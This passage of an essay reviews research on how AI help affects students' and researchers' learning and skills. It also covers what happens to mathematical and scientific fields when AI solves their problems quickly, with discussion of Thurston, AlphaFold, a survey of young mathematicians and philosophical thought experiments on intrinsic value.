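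Worked examples have the advantage only while the learner is a beginner. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and two colleagues reported experiments with apprentices in mechanical trades. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience the difference shrank, and eventually solving problems worked better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows how to do a step gains nothing from reading an explanation of it, and would do better to practise choosing the step.

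Students tend to learn more from worked examples when they are new to a subject, have to keep many parts of a problem in mind at once, and mainly need to master a known method. They tend to learn more from trying the problem first when they know enough to make several sensible attempts and need to understand a concept, provided someone then explains where the attempts fell short.

A researcher can be both an expert and a beginner. A number theorist, for example, is an expert on the primes but may be close to a beginner in the geometry that an AI proof uses. A few well-chosen examples would probably teach them more about that geometry than months of trying to reinvent the technique, and AI can supply some of those examples. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by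 ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, while those who received no help improved by less than 2%.

### What happens when students can ask for the answer

In the older experiments, a teacher decided when students would see a solution. A student with a chatbot can get a hint, a worked example or a finished answer at any moment, and has to choose which to ask for.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam with no help. The researchers varied only the help available during practice. Some classes had their books and notes. Others could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, through an ordinary chat window. The remaining classes had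 a tutoring version of GPT-4, which was given the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes and instructed to give hints, not answers.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, however, the tutoring group scored about the same as the students who had never had AI, and the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower. Because the exam was hard, that 17% was a difference of only about 5 marks out of 100 (about 27 compared with about 32), or a fifth of a standard deviation.

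The students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same thing, it was right only 51% of the time. Wrong answers don't seem to explain the poor exam results, though, because students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had been more error-prone on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students used the chatbot as a crutch. A more accurate chatbot would be easier to rely on in this way, so newer models would not necessarily solve the problem. Despite their poor exam results, students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

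The study covered one school, and the exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the difference lasted. The tutoring version only avoided the harm. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as students with a textbook, but learned no more.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults extending a skill they already had. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations.

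The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for the AI group, and many of theirs came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so they had to understand it to continue. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from working through these errors, which is close to Kapur's idea that a failed attempt draws attention to what a concept is for.

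The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, fixed their own errors and averaged 65%. The best average, 86%, came from two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. But the two top scorers had seen the complete answer before they understood it. If their result holds in a larger sample, how hard people work on an answer matters more for learning than whether they found it themselves.

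All of this took about an hour. The programmers received a flat fee and had no reason to expect to ever need Trio again. People may put more effort into learning a tool their job depends on.

Other experiments suggest that having help available can also make people less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)*, researchers gave 354 people a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could get solutions from an AI assistant by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used it did worse on these than people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped more of them, even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, a study of logic puzzles, found that people asked for help more often when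 they had to give up less to get it.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

Two of the researchers on the Turkish study, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, later worked on a much larger trial with a more encouraging result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 classes and 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026, in subjects including statistics, optimization and machine learning. The researchers helped instructors design their own AI tools, and randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which would wait a term. The instructors built coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated companies for students to interview.

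Students in the classes that started at once scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI than students in the waiting classes. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, and Li and colleagues could not tell which of the tools were responsible. Most of the instructors had required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, so the result fits well with the experiments on trying first. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own. If so, the trial compares tools that a teacher had thought about with whatever students were already doing, rather than AI with no AI.

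An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, with no AI, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The 9% of users who had it write the essay submitted better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote another one unaided.

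The results from Turkey and from this experiment may differ because the students had to learn different things. The undergraduates were learning how gene editing works, which requires a clear explanation, and a chatbot can give one. The Turkish pupils were learning to solve equations, which requires practice, and they miss that practice when a chatbot gives them the answer. Research requires both kinds of learning. A biologist who asks AI to explain an unfamiliar method is in much the same position as the undergraduates, while a doctoral student who asks it to prove their next lemma is closer to the Turkish pupils.

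Contractor and Reyes also mention an experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI system that drafts documents. Senior lawyers did better work afterwards without it, but junior lawyers did not. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the expertise reversal effect, in which beginners gain most from good examples. But a finished draft doesn't show the steps behind it or the reasons for them, and the senior lawyers could probably work those out themselves. An AI proof without explanation may likewise teach a professor a good deal and a student almost nothing.

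Some classes in the trial by Li and colleagues were at graduate level, which is about as close as the randomized evidence gets to research. There seems to be no published trial in which doctoral students or working scientists did their own research with and without AI and then took a skills test.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Even if research training continues despite AI, researchers could later lose their skills through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

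Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) and their co-authors studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. If AI caused the drop, a few months of assistance made experienced doctors miss adenomas that they would previously have found.

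But nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find, perhaps because doctors used the AI for the more worrying cases. The season also changed, and other things at the centres may have changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

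A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up, and recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared. The less experienced doctors therefore found growths more often while using AI, but learned nothing measurable from it.

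The two results are less contradictory than they look. The Norwegian figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with a moderate decline among the experienced doctors. They also leave out the smallest growths, which are the easiest to miss and so perhaps the first an out-of-practice doctor would overlook. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors even when they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. For now, the loss of established skill is a reasonable worry, but only one suggestive study supports it, and a better-designed study found evidence against it.

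### From an hour of schoolwork to years of research

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and the longest followed each class for a term at a time, whereas a doctorate takes years. The short experiments could understate the harm, because many skills build on earlier ones, and a programmer who never learns to find errors will struggle with everything that requires it. They could also exaggerate the harm, because someone who does badly in a quiz on Trio may learn the library properly the first time their own program fails.

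*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are acquiring new abilities, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Companies have records on that scale, but these mostly show people using abilities they already have. We can't determine from either whether this generation of students is learning less than the last one.

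The closest thing to long-term evidence on highly skilled people comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs in their practice records that they were relying on AI. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had made it onto teams for the leading student competitions. Among those who had started since AI became available and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards practice that looked reliant on AI went with better results in events that ban it.

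One explanation is that very able people use AI to practise more and others use it to practise less. The researchers favour a similar explanation, and suggest that competitions without AI select the people who have really learned. But the records can't show causation, and some people may have turned to AI because their progress had already stalled. If the pattern carries over to research, the most talented doctoral students will be fine, but an average across all students would hide what happens to the rest.

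A doctoral student working on an open problem must also learn to judge whether an approach deserves another month, or whether the statement they are trying to prove is even true. School exercises don't teach this, because students can assume that each exercise has a solution and that the methods in the last chapter will be enough. Advisers often choose problems with this training in mind, as the Fields medallists point out in their declaration. None of the experiments measures how well people learn to make these judgments.

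An adviser could teach this judgment with a solved problem, as long as the student doesn't know the solution. Gowers learned from Fermat's equation for cubes two centuries after Euler had solved it. AI makes this harder because the student can get the answer whenever the work becomes unpleasant, and research is unpleasant most of the time. The experiment with fractions is only limited evidence of how people respond to having the answer available, but it suggests they respond badly.

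But many students have had too little help. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Amir Moradifam observes that support with advanced mathematics used to depend on having the right mentor or belonging to a strong department. Moradifam argues that someone who is already mathematically mature can now make real progress on difficult material without waiting for the perfect teacher. Students who would otherwise have given up on a subject lose nothing by getting help, because they would not have worked through the problems on their own.

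### Whether the skills still matter if AI has them

Losing these skills may matter less than the argument so far has assumed. Few scientists can work out by hand what their statistical software does, and science has not suffered much. Moradifam compares AI with a calculator, which harms students who get it too early but not those who already understand arithmetic. Once students understand arithmetic, it hardly matters if they get worse at long division.

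To make this objection as strong as possible, Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is more accurate than people at the core tasks of science. They reply that when most scientists stopped using a skill in the past, it passed to specialists and toolmakers, whom anyone could question. Earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out a whole investigation and check it. Scientists who can no longer do any of this themselves would have no independent way to tell if AI had gone wrong in a new area.

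This argument is persuasive for a field like medicine, where it takes an expert to judge whether messy data support a conclusion. It is less persuasive for mathematics. Lean can check a formal proof without relying on the AI system that wrote it, so people can trust a theorem without being able to prove it themselves. They still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but that usually takes much less skill than finding the proof.

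Heidari and Mohseni also want researchers to be able to carry on if a particular AI system becomes unavailable. Textbooks would help, but probably not enough. They cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that scientists pass on some skills in person because nobody can fully write them down. If one generation never acquires such a skill, the next can't simply look it up. If a company suddenly withdrew its model, it would take years to train mathematicians to work without it.

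Anyone who cares about understanding has a more direct reason to keep some of these skills. People need preparation to follow an explanation, and the experiments suggest that practice at solving problems is part of it, at least once they know the basics. Students may therefore have to prove many small theorems themselves before they can follow an AI system's explanation of a large one. But they can practice on theorems that people proved long ago, so their need for practice is not a reason to leave any particular problem open.

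## What happens to a research field when its problems are solved quickly

Most students who practice on old theorems hope to prove something new one day. If AI takes away that hope, they may leave, and fewer people will remain to explain the solutions or think of new questions. William Thurston saw something similar happen in the 1970s in a field where he had solved many of the problems himself.

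### Foliations and geometrization

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a closed book. When Thurston began studying foliations as a graduate student, several groups of mathematicians were working on them. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Thurston heard that mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and fairly soon Thurston turned to other subjects too.

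Many interesting questions remained that he thought people could probably have answered, so he did not think he had used up the good problems. He partly blamed the way he had written his papers. The field was young and its researchers had no standard background, but he drew on anything he knew and recorded his conclusions without explaining how he thought about them. He also left little for others to gain. Other mathematicians wanted answers they could use in their own work, as he had assumed, but they wanted even more to understand the subject themselves, and they needed credit for theorems of their own.

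Thurston behaved differently with his next subject, the geometrization conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. He proved it for a large class of spaces, then put most of his effort into teaching the concepts through notes and lectures. He was slow to announce or publish other theorems he knew how to prove, which gave other people a chance to get credit for them. Some mathematicians found their own proofs of his main theorem, which led to interesting new concepts. By 1994 the subject was thriving, and many mathematicians had a working knowledge of it.

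This is Thurston's own account of two cases. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars use his essay, warns against drawing general conclusions from the remarks of famous mathematicians, whose opinions differ and change. The two subjects also differed in ways unrelated to his behavior. Geometrization drew on about ten existing theories, so it might have attracted people anyway. He could also be generous with credit the second time because he no longer felt a strong need to compete for it.

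Still, if he is right that good problems remained, people can abandon a field long before it runs out of them. Those who gave up foliations could move to another part of mathematics. But AI systems solve problems in many parts of mathematics at once, so a student who wants to avoid competing with them may have to leave mathematics.

### Credit for theorems

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians create value by introducing new concepts, but universities reward them only for theorems. This worked well enough while a hard theorem usually required a new concept, because the same person supplied both.

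He uses his own career as an example. He considers a pair of definitions his most original work. Once he had them, the theorem they led to was easy to prove, and he never submitted the paper containing them to a journal. His reputation comes mostly from another paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. If an AI system had settled the conjecture first, he would still have his definitions but would not have the proof to show a hiring committee.

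The work that remains after a solution earns even less. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for her work on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, had a multi-year project to formalize that work. According to Bessis, the startup Math Inc joined the project, used what the contributors had learned, went silent, and then announced a complete 200,000-line formal proof.

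Nobody could easily build on Math Inc's formal proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing step "canonization", which means reworking a one-off formal proof into general definitions and results that fit the rest of the library. The Mathlib contributors could still do this arguably more valuable work, but Bessis thinks they had lost their reason to, because Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first and nobody gets much credit for cleaning up. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics, advised young people to work on "less shiny projects that are less likely to be destroyed". Students had received much the same advice about foliations.

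At his last conference talk, Bessis announced a new theorem at the bottom of the final slide, hoping that some young mathematician would write out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the theorem removed anyone's incentive to do so. A claimed result that nobody can use may therefore attract less work than an open problem, even when no AI is involved.

Credit can also make people better at research. Thurston noticed that when a mathematician of average standing proves an important theorem, they usually become much more productive. They gain confidence, colleagues take them more seriously and include them in more conversations, and the new way of thinking often works on other problems. Some of them may have been improving already. But if Thurston is right, when AI proves such a theorem first, mathematics loses some of the later work of the person who would have proved it, as well as the pleasure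 of winning.

A professor who commented on Bessis's essay wrote that the colleagues he knows care more about what each person brings to the community than about theorems. He suspects that researchers at elite universities feel more threatened than he does. The professor already has a job, though, and Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, worries that research mathematics may not last as a profession outside the most elite institutions.

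Universities could change what they reward. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the end of an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete for priority and long publication lists. They want departments to hire people partly for their talks, discussions and mentoring. Thurston asked for something similar in 1994, but three decades later theorems still counted most. Departments had little reason to change then, because a good theorem was fairly reliable evidence of a good mathematician. They have more reason now that anyone with enough computing power can produce a good theorem.

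### Problems that a newcomer can solve

A doctoral student needs a problem that is new but not too hard. Jeremy Avigad (2026) writes in *The Future of Mathematics* that mathematicians usually find one by making up an easier version of a problem that is too difficult, solving that, and then varying the details. He says that results of this kind would have made respectable papers a year earlier, but that people can now easily generate them with AI.

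Bessis explains that these problems are so exposed because much of what mathematicians have yet to prove can be proved by connecting ideas already in print. He calls these unmade connections the Overhang and thinks most published research draws on it. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, whereas a language model can train on the whole literature. Sensible advisers choose problems from the Overhang because a student has a fair chance of solving them. Bessis regards the resulting papers as partly research and partly a way for the community to keep in practice.

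Mathematicians have also added to the Overhang as they used it, because connecting two ideas usually introduces new concepts and questions. An AI proof that nobody reads uses up a problem and adds nothing to the Overhang. When people do read an AI proof, it can lead to more work. Will Sawin, for example, improved on the unit distance disproof.

Terence Tao worries about running out of good problems, partly because they have become harder to find. On 8 September, the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote on Mastodon that AI had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. Some problems are certainly still too hard for AI, but nobody can tell which ones, because the systems change so fast and the companies don't report their failures. An adviser used to be able to judge a problem by who had tried it. Now a student may spend two years on a question with no way of knowing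 that AI could have settled it on the first afternoon. Tao concludes that promising problems have become the scarce and precious resource.

A student can still learn from a problem that someone else has solved, but no one can build a career on solved problems while universities hire people for proving new theorems. When problems are solved quickly, the field runs short of problems that can both train students and help them get jobs.

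### Keeping ideas secret

Tao added that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians would then have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions, which he says would reverse centuries of open science.

Antonio Auffinger's *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) suggests that mathematicians used to share their plans so freely because turning even a complete outline into a proof took enormous effort. A mathematician could describe a plan to a visitor and still be months ahead. If AI can turn the outline into a proof overnight, sharing it gives away most of what someone else could steal.

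Colleagues have told Auffinger that they will no longer post their papers on the public site where mathematicians share new work. Trainees have rushed papers out, afraid that others would quickly carry out strategies already outlined in earlier work. He has begun telling his students to be extra careful about what they share. These are anecdotes from one mathematician's circle over a few weeks, and nobody seems to have measured how common either withholding or rushing is. Both would harm a field, because other researchers would get some ideas too late and some half-finished.

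Tristan Buckmaster, Alpöge's collaborator on fluid flow, accuses AI companies of mining mathematicians' unpublished work, private notes and grant applications in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026). He sees an "egregious conflict of interest" because the companies compete with their own customers, using internal models that the public cannot access. Even if no company misuses a customer's notes, a student who thinks one might has good reason not to ask a chatbot about their best idea.

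Buckmaster thinks senior mathematicians have a duty to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs and to recognize their contributions. No student could match the effort behind OpenAI's proof, which reportedly took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. He expects computing on that scale to become much more widely available. That would let students compete, but it would also let anyone who overhears an idea try it immediately.

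Biologists faced a similar problem during the Human Genome Project. According to Auffinger, the Bermuda Principles called for laboratories to release DNA sequences quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure proper recognition for data producers, and it gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies. Auffinger does not claim to know what the mathematical equivalent would be. It would probably be harder to enforce, because a DNA sequence is much easier to trace to a laboratory than a half-formed idea is to a conversation.

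### A survey of young mathematicians

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI startup, spoke to about 150 people at Berkeley. He warned the students that their profession "might not even exist" when they graduated, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The students were angry and interrupted him with questions on every slide.

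*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9% said they had become more likely to. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the same survey that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated, while 76% expected a permanent job to be harder to get and 7% expected it to be easier. Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be "very happy".

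Many mathematicians pay for AI even though it discourages them. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that in an MIT mathematics department survey, 55% of those who answered disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. But more than 60% of those who used it bought subscriptions with their own money, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

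The sample probably includes too many pessimists. The three researchers, all at MIT, first wrote the questionnaire for their own department because they wanted to send the department a letter about the trouble AI was causing. It then spread from one university to another. Nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, and worried people had more reason to answer it and pass it on. If people whose chances had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be about 44% instead of 70%, which is still a lot of people.

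The timing may bias the result the other way. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released 377 results on 6 October, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In the main question, a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% also counts the same as one who has decided to leave. A lower chance doesn't always mean less desire to stay, since some people may just expect fewer jobs, though the figures on motivation suggest that jobs are not the whole explanation. The survey measures what people expected in one alarming autumn, and finding out how many left will take a few years of enrollment and hiring records.

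This group's views are still useful. Avigad found the tone of mathematicians' responses on blogs "generally positive and encouraging". But DeepTech points out that Fields medallists, company executives and senior professors, who don't need to find a first job, have started most of the public discussion.

### Structural biology after AlphaFold

Structural biologists have had five years to react to an AI system that answers their field's main question. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers used to spend much time and money working out each shape by experiment. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape without an experiment, and in July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions.

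Researchers can keep working in a field after its problems are solved quickly. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that people determine protein structures by experiment at nearly the same rate as before AlphaFold. Experimenters seem to use its predictions to help with their work. Research that builds on protein structures did change, with basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rising by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein found no sign so far of a similar shift in early-stage drug development.

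The 15 to 40% figure comes from comparing two groups of proteins, so some of it may be work that would otherwise have gone to the better-known group. But AlphaFold did remove a large obstacle for biologists studying obscure proteins.

A separate comparison of 530,495 proteins suggests that the experimenters themselves became less adventurous. For proteins with good AlphaFold predictions, the number of experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of already-studied proteins rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise, and structures with new folds became less common. These results don't necessarily contradict Hill and Stein. If people move from other proteins to well-predicted ones, experiments on the well-predicted ones can increase while the total stays flat. Experimenters may also stay close to what they know while the biologists who use their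 structures branch out.

Both results look different from what happened to foliations. One reason is that AlphaFold's predictions left the experimenters something to do. Many predictions match the experimental data very closely, but some are wrong about the overall shape or the details even when the program gives them high confidence. They also provide little information about how a protein interacts with molecules left out of the prediction. An experimental structure was therefore still a new result that could earn the experimenters credit. By contrast, once Lean has checked a proof, there is almost nothing left to confirm.

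AlphaFold's predictions also helped newcomers get started, much as Thurston's notes on three-dimensional spaces did. A biologist can easily take a prediction and go straight to their own question. The Jacobian counterexample is also easy to use, but 17 million lines of Lean about the Riemann hypothesis are easy to use only for people who just need to know that it is true. So the history of AlphaFold is encouraging mainly for fields in which AI answers one kind of question and leaves the next to people. We can learn less from it about systems that can also answer the next question.

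### Narrower topics and new bottlenecks

The largest study of AI's effect on science suggests that individual scientists gain while their fields become narrower. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, physics and medicine. They trained a language model to recognize papers whose authors had used AI and identified 310,957, less than 1% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

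To measure how wide a range of topics a set of papers covers, they turned the title and abstract of each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. For a sample of *n* papers at the points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they found the average point *c* and then the distance from it to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

In the median sample, papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that did not. The difference appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller fields. The amount of available data seemed to explain it, while funding and the original popularity of a topic did not. Researchers use AI where data is already plentiful, which leaves out many questions about how natural phenomena first arose.

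A gap of under 5% is small, and the measure depends on the single most distant paper in each sample. The study also compares two kinds of paper, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish what AI caused. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, and the study leaves out mathematics, so it is only a rough guide to what research agents will do.

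Papers that cite the same earlier paper often cite one another too, because their authors are developing a subject together. Hao and colleagues found that this happened 22% less often when the earlier paper had used AI. They call the result "lonely crowds", many people working on the same popular topic without much contact. Thurston observed that most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject, even when they are making progress, unless colleagues share their excitement. If other scientists are similar, a lack of contact with colleagues could lead people to leave a crowded topic as well as an empty one.

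Teams that used AI also had fewer junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams. The gap was much smaller for established scientists, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. But junior scientists who used AI were somewhat more likely to go on to lead a project, and did so about 16 months sooner. AI may leave fewer openings for beginners while improving the prospects of those who get them, or ambitious young scientists may have been quicker to take up AI.

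If AI speeds up only some stages of research, work may pile up at the slower ones, such as testing hypotheses in a laboratory. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the jam. The backlog would at least give work to people who can run experiments, but the work might not be good, because many of the hypotheses could be mediocre ones suggested by AI. A student who spends four years testing them may learn less about choosing a question than one who had to think of a hypothesis first.

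In mathematics, the backlog consists of proofs that nobody can explain, and explaining one earns a mathematician much less credit than a successful experiment earns a biologist.

### New questions in place of old ones

Optimists reply that a field doesn't end when people finish its list of problems. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at the DeepMind Institute and Carnegie Mellon, contrasts two models of progress in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026). In the "checklist" model, mathematics advances when somebody solves a problem recently designated as major. In the "generative encounter" model, progress has no fixed end, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes and experience. A fast solver leaves mathematicians with less to do only in the first model.

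She is surely right that mathematics cannot run out of problems, and the pessimists don't say it will. Tao's complaint is that promising problems are hard to find among an unlimited supply. Thurston likewise thought that plenty of questions about foliations remained when people abandoned the field. New questions can replace old ones only if someone is willing to work on them, and that depends on whether people can learn the subject and make a living from it.

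Auffinger thinks many of the new questions could come from other sciences. Topology once helped biologists understand how enzymes untangle DNA, and studying how gene frequencies drift over time led mathematicians to new kinds of random process. Biologists now collect complex data that changes over time and needs new mathematics. Questions from other sciences are promising partly because a biologist, for example, will want to know what an answer means, so explaining it is part of the job.

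Avigad's more general advice to mathematicians begins with "solve harder problems". He argued on 5 October that AI had so far solved open problems by combining available techniques, and that some interesting questions would probably need more than that. Within seven weeks AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had seemed about as hard as problems get. That proof may also combine known techniques, in which case Avigad's description would still hold. But a student who chose a problem because AI cannot solve it yet would be taking a serious risk.

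Avigad also advises mathematicians to "think bigger thoughts", and here his argument is better. Mathematicians choose their own problems and decide which solutions they like. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann offered Gauss three topics for the lecture he had to give to qualify for a teaching position at Göttingen. Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann was least prepared for. In the lecture Riemann introduced the general idea of a manifold, a kind of space that people can study without placing it inside a larger one. Einstein later relied on this geometry for general relativity. Avigad argues that no current method of training AI could have rewarded Riemann's choices, because their benefits were so diffuse and took so long to appear.

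A hiring committee would have had the same difficulty. The lecture did not appear in print until 1868, after Riemann's death, and Felix Klein remembered that much of it seemed "dark and difficult to understand" to young mathematicians at the time. The lecture helped Riemann's career because Göttingen required candidates to give one and had Gauss there to judge it. Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal to hire people partly for their talks would restore some of this arrangement, if departments have people who can recognize a good idea before anyone has used it to prove a theorem.

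## Whether difficulty and skill make solving good in itself

The benefits described so far, such as ideal numbers, skilled students and busy research fields, are all things that solving problems leads to. To test whether solving is also good for its own sake, we need a case in which it leads to nothing. Suppose a mathematician who lives alone on an island proves a difficult theorem after years of work and dies the next morning, and a storm destroys the notes. Nobody ever learns the theorem or the method. If those years were still better for containing the proof, solving has final value.

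### What thought experiments can settle

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903, used a similar method. *Intrinsic value* (2026), a course handout, explains his isolation test, in which we ask what value a thing would have if it existed entirely alone. Moore wanted to prevent people from confusing a thing's intrinsic value with its goodness as a means, a common mistake he warns against in a chapter called *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Someone who says that a student's failed proof was worth the effort may only be thinking of what the student learned. Nobody can make that mistake about the proof on the island, because nothing comes of it.

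The test can't settle a disagreement, though. Moore held that no other truth can prove or disprove a judgment about what is good in itself, so if two people imagine the island and reach opposite conclusions, neither can offer evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he seems to have assumed that such judgments are objectively true, and so that one of the two would be right.

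The test can also remove too much. Being the first to prove a theorem means nothing in a universe with only one mathematician. Moore himself thought a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Difficulty alone may be worthless and skill alone worth little, yet doing something difficult skilfully may be very valuable. So we can't test the parts separately and add up the results.

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, tests whether anything matters to us except how our lives feel. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, and the Oxford blog Practical Ethics suggests that one obvious thing missing from life on the machine is real achievement.

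But people might refuse because they have families to look after, or because they don't trust the machine. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes a victim who is on the machine without knowing it, so we only have to judge whether that life is as good as it seems. But the victim lacks true beliefs and real friends as well as achievements, and someone has deceived them. The example doesn't show which of these things makes the life worse.

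The experience machine thought experiment also has to change a little for mathematics, because a person floating in a tank could really prove a theorem in their head. Suppose the machine produces the feeling of a breakthrough, but the proof is nonsense. Most of us would rather have a real proof than be equally delighted with a nonsensical one. But someone who reads the real proof in a journal also has a real proof. The thought experiment therefore gives us a reason to care about being in touch with the truth, but no reason to think we must find it ourselves.

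### Lessing and Aristotle

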